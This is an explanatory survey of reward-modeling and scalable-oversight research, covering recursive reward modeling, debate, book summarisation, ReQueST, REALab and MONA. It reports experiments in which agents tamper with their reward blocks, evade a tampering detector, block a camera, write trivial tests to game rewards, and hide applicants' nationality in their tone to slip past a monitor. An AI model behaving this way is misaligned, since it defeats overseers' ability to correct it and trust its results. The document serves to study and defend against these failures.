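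Shah and colleagues found that more varied training prevented the failure in the coin game, but designers have to anticipate which features to vary. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to find these features automatically. David Krueger, who had worked on the 2018 proposal, was a co-author.

Their example is a mouse looking for cheese that is usually in the corner of a maze. Suppose the best possible return in any maze is 1, and the cheese is elsewhere in 1 percent of mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that comes within 0.01 of the best average return may still produce such a mouse. The team proposed having an adversary choose the mazes in which the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible return. The adversary would keep choosing mazes with the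 cheese outside the corner until the mouse learned to look for it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy close to optimal under this kind of training cannot misgeneralise its goal in any maze the adversary can choose. Existing algorithms only approximate this training, and in experiments they were more robust than ordinary training but sometimes still failed. The proof also assumes that the reward is reliable in unusual mazes, which the researchers acknowledge may not hold in practice. This assumption is especially demanding for reward modeling, because a reward model is likely to have the fewest labels for unusual situations.

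## How would people train agents on tasks they cannot judge?

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling for outcomes that a user can't easily judge alone, such as a complete computer chip design or a novel. The user first trains agent 1 with ordinary reward modeling, on a task simple enough to judge unaided. Agent 1 then helps the user evaluate agent 2, agent 2 helps evaluate agent 3, and so on. Each helper might summarise large amounts of material, look up background information, interpret what happens inside the next agent's network, or solve a small problem the user gives it.

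Agent $k-1$ only has to help the user evaluate agent $k$'s result, not do agent $k$'s task. Evaluating must be easier and narrower than the task itself, or the user gains nothing by training agent $k-1$ first. The proposal therefore depends at every level on evaluation being easier than doing the task.

The method is easiest to picture as training one agent after another. In practice, the team thought it might make more sense to train all the agents together, so that each helper learns on the kind of work it will have to evaluate. The agents could be copies of a single network.

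### Evaluating a novel

Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. The user would have to read a whole novel to judge it, so each label would take a long time to produce. The user therefore trains helpers that summarise the plot, check spelling and grammar, summarise how the characters develop, and assess how well the prose flows. Each helper deals with one aspect of the book, writes much less text than the novelist, and does a job that most educated people could do.

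The paper works out only this level, but some of the helpers' work is also hard for the user to judge. A user can check a reported spelling mistake by looking at the sentence, but checking a plot summary means reading the novel. One solution is to first train another agent to summarise single chapters. The user then has to read only one chapter to check each summary.

| Agent | Task | What the user consults when judging it |
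|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summarise one chapter | The chapter |
| 2 | Summarise the plot of a novel | Agent 1's chapter summaries |
| 3 | Write a novel | Agent 2's plot summary and the reports on spelling, characters and prose |

The user plans this chain from the bottom row up and trains it from the top row down. In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Leike said that to plan it, he would ask which aspects of the final task he cared about, assign a helper to each, and repeat the process for each helper until he reached tasks he could judge himself. In his example of chip design, one helper might report on the chip's speed and another on its heat. If the heat report was too complex to judge, he would assign more helpers to it.

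Even with helpers, the user can't assess everything agent 3 writes during training. The reward model therefore learns to predict the judgments the user makes using the helpers' reports, and agent 3 trains on those predictions.

Between them, the helpers must check every aspect of the task that matters. If none of them checks whether the novel is original, an agent could retell a famous book with new names and still be rewarded for its plot, spelling, characters and prose. The CoastRunners boat failed in the same way, earning a high score without finishing the race.

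Leike and colleagues suggested training one agent to propose a list of aspects and another to point out what the list omits. Alternatively, the user could judge a list by its results in the real world. In the interview, Leike expected that human experts would write these lists for a long time. He thought three to five levels might be enough for many tasks, and that people would need agents to propose the lists only for tasks far beyond human understanding.

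The team compared the arrangement to a company in which managers assess their staff with help from other teams, and more senior managers assess those managers. The user can give feedback anywhere in the hierarchy. But as the hierarchy grows, the user does a smaller share of the evaluation and leaves more of the details to the agents.

### The worst weakness in a plan

Leike and colleagues also used logic to describe how far the method might extend, borrowing an analogy that Geoffrey Irving and co-authors had introduced for a related proposal. In ordinary reward modeling, an agent proposes a behaviour $x$ and the user checks whether it is acceptable, written $\varphi(x)$. The agent must find an $x$ that makes $\varphi(x)$ true. The round-trip problem has the same form.

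A reader on LessWrong could not see how adding a helper changed the logic. Leike answered in the discussion under Vika's announcement with an example. Suppose agent 2 proposes a plan $x$, and agent 1 names the plan's greatest weakness, $y$. The user decides whether $y$ really is a weakness and how serious it is, then passes or rejects the plan. Agent 2 wins if the plan passes, and agent 1 wins if it doesn't. Agent 2 is therefore looking for a plan that satisfies

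$$\exists x\, \forall y\; \varphi(x, y)$$

In words, there is a plan $x$ that passes for every weakness $y$ agent 1 names. "There is" and "for every" are quantifiers, and each further level of recursion adds another, alternating between the two. At a third level, for instance, an agent could criticise the criticism.

The user can make one check instead of many. Suppose a plan could fail in 1,000 ways and the user needs a minute to check each. Checking them all would take nearly 17 hours. If agent 1 always names the most serious weakness, the user needs only one minute, because when that weakness doesn't make the plan fail, the others won't either.

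Leike and colleagues note that mathematicians can write almost every formal statement they care about with a finite number of alternating quantifiers. They take this as a sign that recursive reward modeling could cover a very wide range of tasks.

Christiano called the analogy loose because the agents don't find the best answer at each step. The logic works only if agent 1 finds the worst weakness every time, but a trained agent finds only the weaknesses it has learned to find. The user then learns that the plan survives those, which is much weaker than knowing it survives the worst one. Training could also make this problem worse, since agent 2 earns reward for any plan whose flaws agent 1 overlooks. The analogy shows which problems the method could solve with perfect agents, but not how well real agents would do.

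### Do errors accumulate?

If agent 1 summarises chapters badly, the user may reward agent 2 for a misleading plot summary, which may then lead the user to reward agent 3 for a bad novel. Leike and colleagues left open whether such errors grow from level to level or whether training can reduce them, for example by using several helpers or training agents to look for mistakes. A year later, Leike told the Future of Life Institute that his team had not done much work on this.

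A simple formula shows how much depends on the answer. Let $e_k$ be the share of wrong verdicts at level $k$, starting from $e_0 = 0$. Suppose each level makes new errors in 1 percent of cases and also inherits $c$ times the error rate of the level below:

$$e_k = c\,e_{k-1} + 0.01$$

If $c$ is 2, the error rate reaches 31 percent at the fifth level. If $c$ is 1, it reaches 5 percent at that level and keeps rising by one percentage point per level. If $c$ is one half, it stays below 2 percent however long the chain is. Real errors won't follow this rule exactly, but a long chain is safe only if each level corrects many of the errors from the previous level.

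Leike and colleagues hoped that if accumulation could be limited, they could argue for alignment by induction, the method mathematicians use to prove a statement about all natural numbers. To cover every agent in the chain, they would have to show that ordinary reward modeling produces an aligned agent 1, and that whenever agent $k-1$ is aligned, a user can, with its help, train an aligned agent $k$.

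"Aligned" would have to mean the same thing at every level. If the second claim shows only that agent $k$ is almost as well aligned as agent $k-1$, the small losses could add up to a large one. The first claim is also in doubt, given the reward hacking in Atari. Leike accepted in the interview that if reward modeling doesn't work without recursion, it can't be used to build a tree of helpers.

### Was the idea new?

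In a comment on Vika's post, Wei Dai asked whether DeepMind's agenda was a subset of Paul Christiano's. He linked to an earlier post in which, he said, Christiano had already proposed applying reward modeling recursively. Dai was happy that Christiano's programme might get more resources but disappointed that DeepMind would probably not offer a more promising approach, or even an independent one.

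Leike replied that he wasn't entirely sure. When his team developed recursive reward modeling, they understood Christiano's central idea, *iterated amplification*, as something quite different. By the time of the discussion, he thought the term covered so many methods, including the training of AlphaGo, that he couldn't tell what it excluded.

Christiano described iterated amplification as a general framework that alternates between two parts. Amplification makes an agent more capable, usually by splitting a task into pieces and having the agent solve each one. Distillation then uses this stronger but slower system as an expert to train a new, efficient agent, which is then amplified in turn. He hoped the final agent would be aligned if neither part destroyed alignment and the expert was always smart enough to train the next agent. He also expected at least one of the two parts to contain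 almost all of the difficulty.

Recursive reward modeling fits this framework. The user's judgement, amplified by the helpers, is the expert, and training the next agent on that judgement is the distillation. Christiano agreed, but understood that DeepMind had developed the method mostly independently. He said he had introduced amplification mainly as a tool for analysis, not to claim credit for every method of this form.

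The DeepMind paper describes its method as an instance of iterated amplification, so there was little disagreement about how to classify it. Dai asked whether the team had read Christiano's earlier post, but nobody answered in the discussion. If Dai described that post correctly, the recursive step was not new in 2018. DeepMind's contribution was to develop it in detail for agents that act in the world. Leike later said this focus on agents was one of the big differences from OpenAI and the research organisation Ought, where he saw more discussion of question-answering systems and language models.

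### Two related methods

*Imitation of expert reasoning* splits up the task rather than its evaluation, which is what recursive reward modeling splits up. Leike and colleagues illustrate it with the question of how many pineapples there are in Denmark. An expert might ask how many people live there, how many pineapples each person eats in a year, and how long shops and households store them, then combine the answers. A model learns to imitate these steps and can call itself to answer each smaller question. Researchers can then speed up the model, run many copies of it, or train another model to predict the answers without the steps.

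People should find a model's behaviour easier to understand and trust when it copies an expert's reasoning, but the model's performance then depends on how good that reasoning is. In recursive reward modeling, the user only has to judge the outcome, so the agent doesn't need to think like a person. It may therefore find better solutions, though in ways the user can't follow.

In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two copies of an agent argue about a question in short, alternating statements. The user reads the exchange and picks the copy that made the most true and useful statements as the winner. The proposal assumes that telling the truth in such a contest is easier than lying. Leike and colleagues doubted whether this holds for claims that are hard to check, and whether people can fairly judge debaters who are more persuasive than they are.

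Debate resembles Leike's example of the plan and its weakness, because in both an opponent tries to show the user what is wrong. But in recursive reward modeling the user is more closely involved in training, the verdict needn't be a simple win or loss, and the agents can do more than exchange text. Christiano commented on Vika's post that debate does not, at first sight, fit his framework. Even so, he and Irving believed that debate and iterated amplification were close enough to equivalent that probably either both would work or neither would.

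### Summaries of whole books

In December 2019, Leike told the Future of Life Institute that the recursive part was still "only in the idea stage". A good test needs a task that people can't judge directly but that existing systems can learn, and few tasks meet both conditions. He considered chess with an amateur as judge. Helpers could colour the threatened squares to make it easier for the amateur to tell whether a position was checkmate. But machines could already play chess, and he thought easier experiments could show how occasional wrong labels affect training.

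Two years later, a team at OpenAI managed by Leike and Christiano tried a more demanding task. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise books, mostly novels, averaging over 100,000 words. A program cut each book into about 200 passages, and the model summarised each one. In further rounds, usually three, it summarised groups of the previous round's summaries until only one summary remained.

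People wrote example summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of the model's own summaries. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to train the summariser. Above the lowest level, people judged a summary by reading the shorter summaries it was based on, not the book. The team considered this a form of recursive reward modeling because the model's lower-level summaries helped people evaluate its higher-level ones.

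The smaller tasks saved people a lot of time. On average, people needed over 12 hours to read a whole book and another hour to summarise it, more than 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks took. The timings support the assumption that evaluating is easier than doing. After reading a passage for two and a half minutes, people took four minutes to write a summary but only a minute and a half to compare two summaries.

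For the main test, the team used 40 popular books published in 2020, after GPT-3's training data ended. Two people read each book, wrote a summary, and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15 percent scored 5. People's summaries sometimes got those scores too, but were significantly better on average. The model's summaries often read like lists of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

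The experiment provides direct evidence that errors accumulate. Ratings of whole-book summaries were significantly lower than ratings at any individual step. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the model's summary described a marriage proposal. A person who saw only that summary at the next level could not have spotted the mistake. People also agreed less often when the summaries they read were less coherent, so errors at one level made the labels at the next less reliable.

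The design caused some of this accumulation of errors. Wu and colleagues told people to judge each summary only against the text the model had received, even if that text was itself a faulty summary. They would have preferred to let people consult the book as well, with the lower summaries as an aid, and thought this might have reduced the accumulation. They chose the simpler version because their models could read only short texts and because the alternative would have made labelling harder. Errors might therefore accumulate more slowly in a system closer to the 2018 proposal, where the user can still inspect the outcome.

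Dividing the task this way can also lose information, even if the model summarises every passage perfectly. A novel may convey growing love or resentment through many small details, none of them important enough to appear in a chapter summary. Someone reading only the summaries would miss a main theme of the book.

The book experiment went beyond one level of recursion, since people gave feedback on summaries at every level, but the deeper feedback brought no visible benefit. Models trained only on the opening part of each book, with a single round of combining summaries, did about as well as models trained on all levels. The last large model trained on all levels was noticeably worse than the one before it, and the team could not explain why. The model could apply its summarizing skill repeatedly, but the results don't show that people can improve a system by judging it through several layers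 of its own work.

### Help with finding flaws

A second OpenAI experiment was closer to Leike's example of the plan and its weakness. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to write short criticisms of summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. The team asked people to find as many flaws in a summary as they could. Some worked unaided, and others had eight of the model's criticisms on screen.

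The summaries came from the model itself, from people doing their best, and from people who had planted a subtle flaw. With help, reviewers reported about 50 percent more flaws overall. They found the planted flaws 45 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent without help.

People with help might have made more criticisms simply by accepting bad suggestions. To test this, the team asked the writers of the misleading summaries to check the criticisms. The writers considered 71 percent valid when the critic had help and 73 percent when the critic had none, so help hardly affected accuracy. With help, the number of valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96.

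Help also lowered people's average rating of the model's own summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. They found flaws in 54 percent of the summaries without help and 78 percent with it. An agent trained on the unaided ratings would thus have been rewarded despite many flaws that people had missed.

This is good evidence that a model can help people evaluate its work, but people could do the task alone in about ten minutes at most. On a harder task, help might be more useful, or people might be less able to tell good criticism from bad. Saunders and colleagues first tried helping people compare answers, the usual form of feedback in reward modeling, but found this harder to work with.

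They also tested whether the model could explain all the flaws it could detect. The model wrote two summaries of the same text, and the team chose between them in two ways. One used the model's own estimate of whether each summary had flaws, and the other used its written criticisms, after people had judged how serious they were. The model's estimates led to better choices, and the difference did not shrink in more capable models. A model can apparently have information about an answer's quality that it doesn't put into words.

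This matters for recursive reward modeling because the user can act only on what the helper reports. But the pattern did not hold on two artificial tasks, addition and reading comprehension, where the written criticisms led to better choices than the estimates did. The estimates could also reflect clues other than flaws, such as the writing style of a person whose answers often had mistakes.

The experiment tested one level of help and no recursion. The team did not use the improved evaluations to train a better summariser. It suggested that researchers could do this next, and then train critics of the critics.

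### How many levels would work?

More recently, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) analyses a chain in which a trusted model oversees a stronger, untrusted one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger model. Adding levels narrows the gap in ability at each step, but it also adds steps that can fail. The study derives the number of levels that gives the best chance of success.

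It describes each side's ability by an Elo rating, as in chess, and models how skill at overseeing or evading oversight depends on general ability. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should take about 91 percent of the points. For a gap of that size in general ability, the study gives these chances that the chain of oversight succeeds:

| Game | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
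| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The chances of success fall further as the overseen system gets stronger. They come from applying the theory to the four games, not from observing real chains of training. The setting is also harsher than in the 2018 proposal, because the stronger model is an opponent at every step, whereas in recursive reward modeling the user has trained each helper to be useful. Still, the induction argument holds only if every step succeeds, and in three of these four games the chain would fail more than 85 percent of the time.

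## What did DeepMind's follow-up experiments find?

Ordinary feedback comes too late to prevent outcomes that are unacceptable even once, as the 2018 proposal noted. DeepMind researchers worked on this problem between 2019 and 2022. They also built agents that could tamper with the feedback they received, and looked for a way to check a reward model without training an agent on it.

### Labelling behaviour that has not happened

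*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) proposed that users label imagined behaviour. Siddharth Reddy did the work as an intern at DeepMind, and Legg and Leike were co-authors. The method, ReQueST, relies on an *environment model*, which predicts what will happen if the agent takes a given action in a given situation. The model normally learns from recorded play before any user gets involved.

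To make a clip, a program repeatedly adjusts a sequence of situations and actions, looking for the sequence $\tau$ that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

Here $J(\tau)$ measures how useful a label for the clip would be, $p(\tau)$ is the clip's probability under the environment model, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on realism. If $\lambda$ is zero, the program may generate clips that could never occur. A large $\lambda$ keeps clips realistic but can exclude the rare events where labels are most needed.

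The program uses four versions of $J$, which respectively favour clips on which several reward models disagree, clips with the highest predicted reward, clips with the lowest, and clips unlike any labelled so far. Clips with the highest predicted reward are the ones that expose reward hacking. In Atari, an agent had to find and exploit an error before a label could correct it, whereas this program looks for errors before any agent acts on them. The user marks each step of a clip as good, unsafe or neutral, the reward models train on these labels, and the cycle repeats until the user is satisfied. An agent acts only after that, using the environment model and the learned reward to plan ahead.

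In one test of ReQueST, an agent had to reach a goal in a square area while avoiding a trap. It started far from the trap during training and close to it in the final evaluation. Two alternative methods, one adapted from Christiano and colleagues' method, used labels only for real behaviour from the training environment. Neither learned about the trap, and their agents got caught in it 75 percent of the time. With ReQueST, the reward model identified every unsafe state and the agent never entered the trap.

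ReQueST also corrected an error in its reward model. The goal was up and to the right of the starting point, and the model at first extrapolated that going further in that direction was even better. ReQueST therefore generated clips in the far corner, the simulated user labeled them neutral, and the error disappeared.

The navigation test favoured ReQueST by design. The researchers wrote the environment model by hand and set $\lambda$ to zero, so ReQueST could place the agent anywhere, including inside the trap. When they evaluated agents from the original starting point, ReQueST did no better than the alternatives. A car-racing game gives better evidence, because ReQueST still outperformed the alternatives with an environment model learned from images. But all the users in these experiments were programs that knew the true reward, and each result comes from three runs.

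Matthew Rahtz, who had rebuilt the 2017 system as a side project, later led a test at DeepMind with real people. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that saw a simulated arena from a first-person view and had to eat three apples, one behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version the arena had no walls, and the agent could fall off the edge.

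Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the arena while trying not to fall, and the environment model learned from their recordings to predict the next video frames. Labelling the clips it generated took ten more hours. For each clip, contractors used the mouse to draw a curve showing how the reward should rise and fall. They labelled 500 clips of random actions, then 200 that the program had optimised for high or low predicted reward.

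A standard agent trained on the true reward fell at least 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. Training with ReQueST involved between 3 and 20 times fewer falls, all of them contractors' mistakes during exploration. The resulting agent was less capable, eating two apples on average, compared with three for the standard agent and one for an agent moving at random.

The learned reward also needed a programmer's help. Contractors drew higher rewards the closer the agent was to an apple, so the best policy would have been to walk up to an apple and stay there. The same problem caused reward pits in Atari. Rahtz and colleagues fixed it with a hand-coded bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward was high and then dropped suddenly, which usually meant that the agent had eaten the apple. They also tried simple labels of good, unsafe and neutral, but only about 10 of the 500 random clips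 showed the agent eating an apple, and the agent barely managed to eat one.

ReQueST needs people who can explore safely and recognise danger. It also works better when danger builds up gradually. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe almost instantly, so there are few near misses to learn from. The team suggested practising with plastic cups, in the hope that the environment model would generalise.

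### Feedback that the agent can corrupt

Rahtz and colleagues also tested a standard agent in a walled arena, where it received its reward through two movable blocks. The farther apart the blocks were, the higher the reward. The agent pushed them as far apart as it could, which kept its reward high whatever else it did, and it barely attempted the apple task.

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) introduced the blocks in *REALab*, a DeepMind platform for studying reward tampering. In most reinforcement learning software, the agent cannot interfere with the reward signal. Kumar and colleagues argued that this will often be untrue in real applications, especially when people provide the feedback. For example, an automated assistant trained on its user's satisfaction might encourage an addiction to simple games, because the user would then be easier to please.

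REALab represents such influence physically, using two blocks. A program writes each reward by moving one block to a set distance from the other, and the agent reads the reward from their positions. If the agent pushes the block that the program moves, the error lasts until the next reward, but pushing the other block makes every later reading wrong. The researchers keep a separate record of the true reward to measure how well the agent does its task and how much it tampers.

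Three kinds of agent behaved differently in the same apple-gathering task. An agent trained on rewards went straight to the blocks, carried them around and ignored the apples. An agent trained to imitate a demonstrator gathered apples and left the blocks alone. A third agent was trained on ratings of its individual actions, which took into account each action's later consequences. It gathered apples as intended until its route brought it close to the blocks, and then it picked them up. Because it was trained to maximise only its next rating, it had an incentive to use the blocks when they were within reach, but not to make a special trip to them.

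### Asking about one action and taking another

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, tried to remove this remaining incentive. Their agent also learns from approval, their term for ratings of single actions. At each step it draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks for a rating of the other, and learns only from that rating.

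Suppose a person would rate gathering apples 1 and pushing the blocks 0, but pushing the blocks adds 10 to any rating the agent reads. An agent rated on the action it just took reads 1 after gathering apples and 10 after pushing, so it learns to push. Now suppose the two are decoupled, so that the action being rated is chosen independently of the action the agent takes, and the agent currently takes each action half the time. Ratings for gathering apples are then 1 or 11, depending on which action the agent took, and average 6. Ratings for pushing are 0 or 10 and average 5. Tampering raises both averages by 5, so gathering apples still averages 1 higher.

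The general argument has the same form. If $k$ is the action the agent asks about in situation $s$, the rating it reads is

$$\tilde{d} = \delta(s, k) + c$$

where $\delta(s,k)$ is the person's actual rating and $c$ is the corruption caused by the action the agent took. A policy gradient method changes the probability of $k$ in proportion to $\tilde{d}$. Because the agent chose $k$ independently of the action it took, $c$ pushes up the probability of every possible query equally on average. Probabilities must add up to 1, so these pushes cancel and only the person's ratings affect the expected change.

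This result depends on two strong assumptions. The person must rate actions accurately, including their long-term effects, and the corruption must add the same amount to every rating. Uesato and colleagues conceded that the second assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails when an action improves only its own rating, such as persuading the user that persuasion is good. In the example, if pushing the blocks added 10 only to ratings of pushing, that action would average 5 while gathering apples stayed at 1, so the agent would again have an incentive to tamper.

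Even then, the outcome depends on how often the agent tampers. If it pushed the blocks only 1 percent of the time, ratings of pushing would average 0.1, well below the 1 for gathering apples. The researchers suspected that decoupling might still work under weaker assumptions if tampering is rare enough during training, but left the proof to future work.

DeepMind tested the method in REALab, on a task in which small apples were worth 1 point each and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the reading was ever wrong by more than 10.

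| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent with a secure reward gained nothing from moving the blocks, so its 6 percent shows roughly how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate. But most of the improvement over the standard agent came from using approval at all, and decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. The researchers warned that how much each contributes depends on the task. Short-sighted approval may be enough if opportunities to tamper lie far from the agent's normal route, but not if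 the agent can tamper with a single action.

The detector was a neural network that penalised suspected tampering and ended the episode when it was confident. It fired in 98 percent of episodes when the team tested it on an ordinary tampering agent. But like a frozen reward model, it became less reliable once an agent was trained against it. That agent learned to spin between the blocks and move each a little at a time, and in 46 percent of episodes it tampered without ending the episode.

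The ratings in these experiments came from a network that had already learned the task with a secure reward, not from people, and training took about 100 million steps. If people gave the ratings, training would have to work with far fewer of them, and each might be harder to give because people would be judging an action without ever seeing its results.

### Comparing rewards without training an agent

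Researchers usually evaluate a learned reward by training an agent on it and watching its behavior. A poor result may only mean that the agent failed to learn, and a good result can also mislead. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) give the example of a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. An agent trained on this reward behaves perfectly while it can reach A. If A later becomes unavailable, the agent chooses C, the user's least preferred outcome.

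Gleave and colleagues, who included Legg and Leike, developed a measure called EPIC that compares two rewards directly. It ignores differences that can't change which policy is best. These are the scale of the reward and potential-based shaping, in which an agent receives the change in value between positions. To remove shaping, EPIC replaces each reward $R(s,a,s')$, for taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and arriving in $s'$, with

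$$R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters stand for situations and actions drawn at random, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those draws. Any shaping value attached to $s$ or $s'$ appears once in the original reward and once, with the opposite sign, in the average, so it cancels. EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of steps and converts it to a distance:

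$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, uncorrelated ones about 0.71, and exact opposites 1.

This improves on the plots of learned against true reward that Ibarz and colleagues used in 2018. Gleave and colleagues turned such plots into a distance measure and found that it could reach 0.56 for two equivalent reward functions, because shaping changes an episode's total reward by an amount that depends on where the episode starts.

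The researchers tested EPIC in a maze where the agent has to go around a wall to reach a goal. They used several methods to learn rewards from synthetic data and measured how far each learned reward was from the true one. They then trained new agents on each learned reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The next table gives the distances for two samples of steps, one from random movement and one from a mix of random movement and expert play. Scores closer to zero are better.

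| Reward | Distance, random sample | Distance, mixed sample | Score, original maze | Score, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | -5.2 | -6.6 |
| Learned from reward values | 0.04 | 0.03 | -5.5 | -6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.06 | -5.6 | -5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.57 | 0.40 | -27.3 | -22.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.40 | -30.4 | -29.1 |

The reward learned from preferences was close to the true reward and trained good agents in both mazes. The reward learned from demonstrations was not close to the true reward. The agent trained alongside it scored a respectable -5.4, but a new agent trained on the same reward did far worse. McKinney and colleagues later studied this pattern in preference learning.

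The researchers designed the Mirage reward to make their own measure, EPIC, fail. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. On the random sample, its EPIC distance from the true reward was smaller than that of any learned reward, yet agents trained on it failed completely. EPIC revealed the problem only with the mixed sample, which contained more visits to that spot.

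Mirage has the same kind of fault that the Atari agents exploited, a large overestimate in a place the data rarely covers. EPIC averages over a sample, so it can miss such a fault for the same reason a reward model can. Gleave and colleagues proved a limit on how much worse an agent trained on the wrong reward can do, but the limit grows if the sample includes too few of the steps the agents take. The comparison also requires the true reward or a good substitute, which users of reward modeling don't normally have. EPIC is therefore most useful for research on tasks with a known reward. For example, *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses it to assess rewards from a model that matches images with text. *STARC* (2023) places it within a broader family of distances between rewards.

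### From Atari to language models

Reward modeling has had its largest effect on language models, where it is better known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI used it to train models to write summaries, and later for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, with people comparing written answers instead of video clips. Models trained this way can become sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear, because people tend to rate such answers highly. Some people concerned about AI safety also argued that the research had sped up progress towards dangerous capabilities by making language models more useful and profitable. Christiano responded in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, that training on human evaluations is the simplest plausible approach to alignment, and that researchers needed a working version before they could make progress on harder problems.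 He thought the effect on capabilities had been small, because imitation worked nearly as well for the products of the time and others would have developed RLHF anyway. He added that avoiding it might only have delayed progress and made it more abrupt later. He did not claim that all RLHF research is beneficial. His argument depends on what other developers would have done without the 2017 work. Nobody can observe that, but those developers had an obvious commercial reason to make models follow instructions.

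### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

In 2025, the laboratory, by then called Google DeepMind, returned to approval with language models as the agents. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, were concerned with reward hacking that takes several steps, such as writing an easy test and then a poor program that passes it. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages the early step because of the reward it makes possible later. MONA removes that connection by training each action only on

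$$r^I + r^A$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how much the action improves future prospects. A reward model trained on human feedback could supply this approval. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer.

Leike and colleagues had objected in 2018 that short-sighted agents would be unlikely to discover anything like AlphaGo's move 37. Farquhar and colleagues agree that this is a drawback, but argue that it may be worth accepting when people can't tell whether a surprising strategy is brilliant or harmful. People's habit of looking ahead when they judge clips can distort a learned reward, but it is an advantage here because approval should take the future into account.

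The team compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them. It received a reward for writing correct tests, but nobody checked whether they covered the whole task. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same answer, which made them trivial to pass. It earned more reward than the MONA model but did worse on a separate set of good tests.

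In another setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided whether to approve the loan. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances did so only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to encode nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English applicant's as a cause for concern, then based its decision on the tone. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality.

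In one experiment, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid the information. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can produce a hidden code, but not that the monitor caused it, even though the result looks like a model learning to evade a monitor.

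The remaining setting was a small grid in which an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. An agent trained with a long horizon used one box to block the camera and then pushed both boxes into the hole, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended. The team also varied the quality of the approval. With very inaccurate approval, a fully short-sighted agent failed at the task, but a slightly longer horizon could restore good performance without causing the agent to block the camera.

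Reward hacking returned when approval depended on real outcomes. In a version of the loan task, the team calculated approval by having a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and checking the result. The agent learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary, and the frozen copy responded to it. Approval therefore has to reflect the overseer's judgment of a plan rather than the reward the plan turns out to earn.

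MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. A model can still flatter a user in one reply, or write a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. The agent also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action.

### Where Google DeepMind stands

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), again including Legg, describe the laboratory's broader approach in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with roughly human-level abilities across most tasks. The paper proposes two defences against misalignment. One is to train an aligned model, partly through *amplified oversight*, in which AI systems help people judge the model's work. The other is to limit the damage a misaligned model could do, for example by monitoring it and restricting its access.

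Amplified oversight continues the central idea of recursive reward modeling. The paper also outlines how developers might combine its measures into safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. These resemble the safety certificates that Leike and colleagues hoped for in 2018. The main change is a greater emphasis on containment. The 2018 proposal was mostly about training aligned agents, while the 2025 approach also includes measures in case that training fails.

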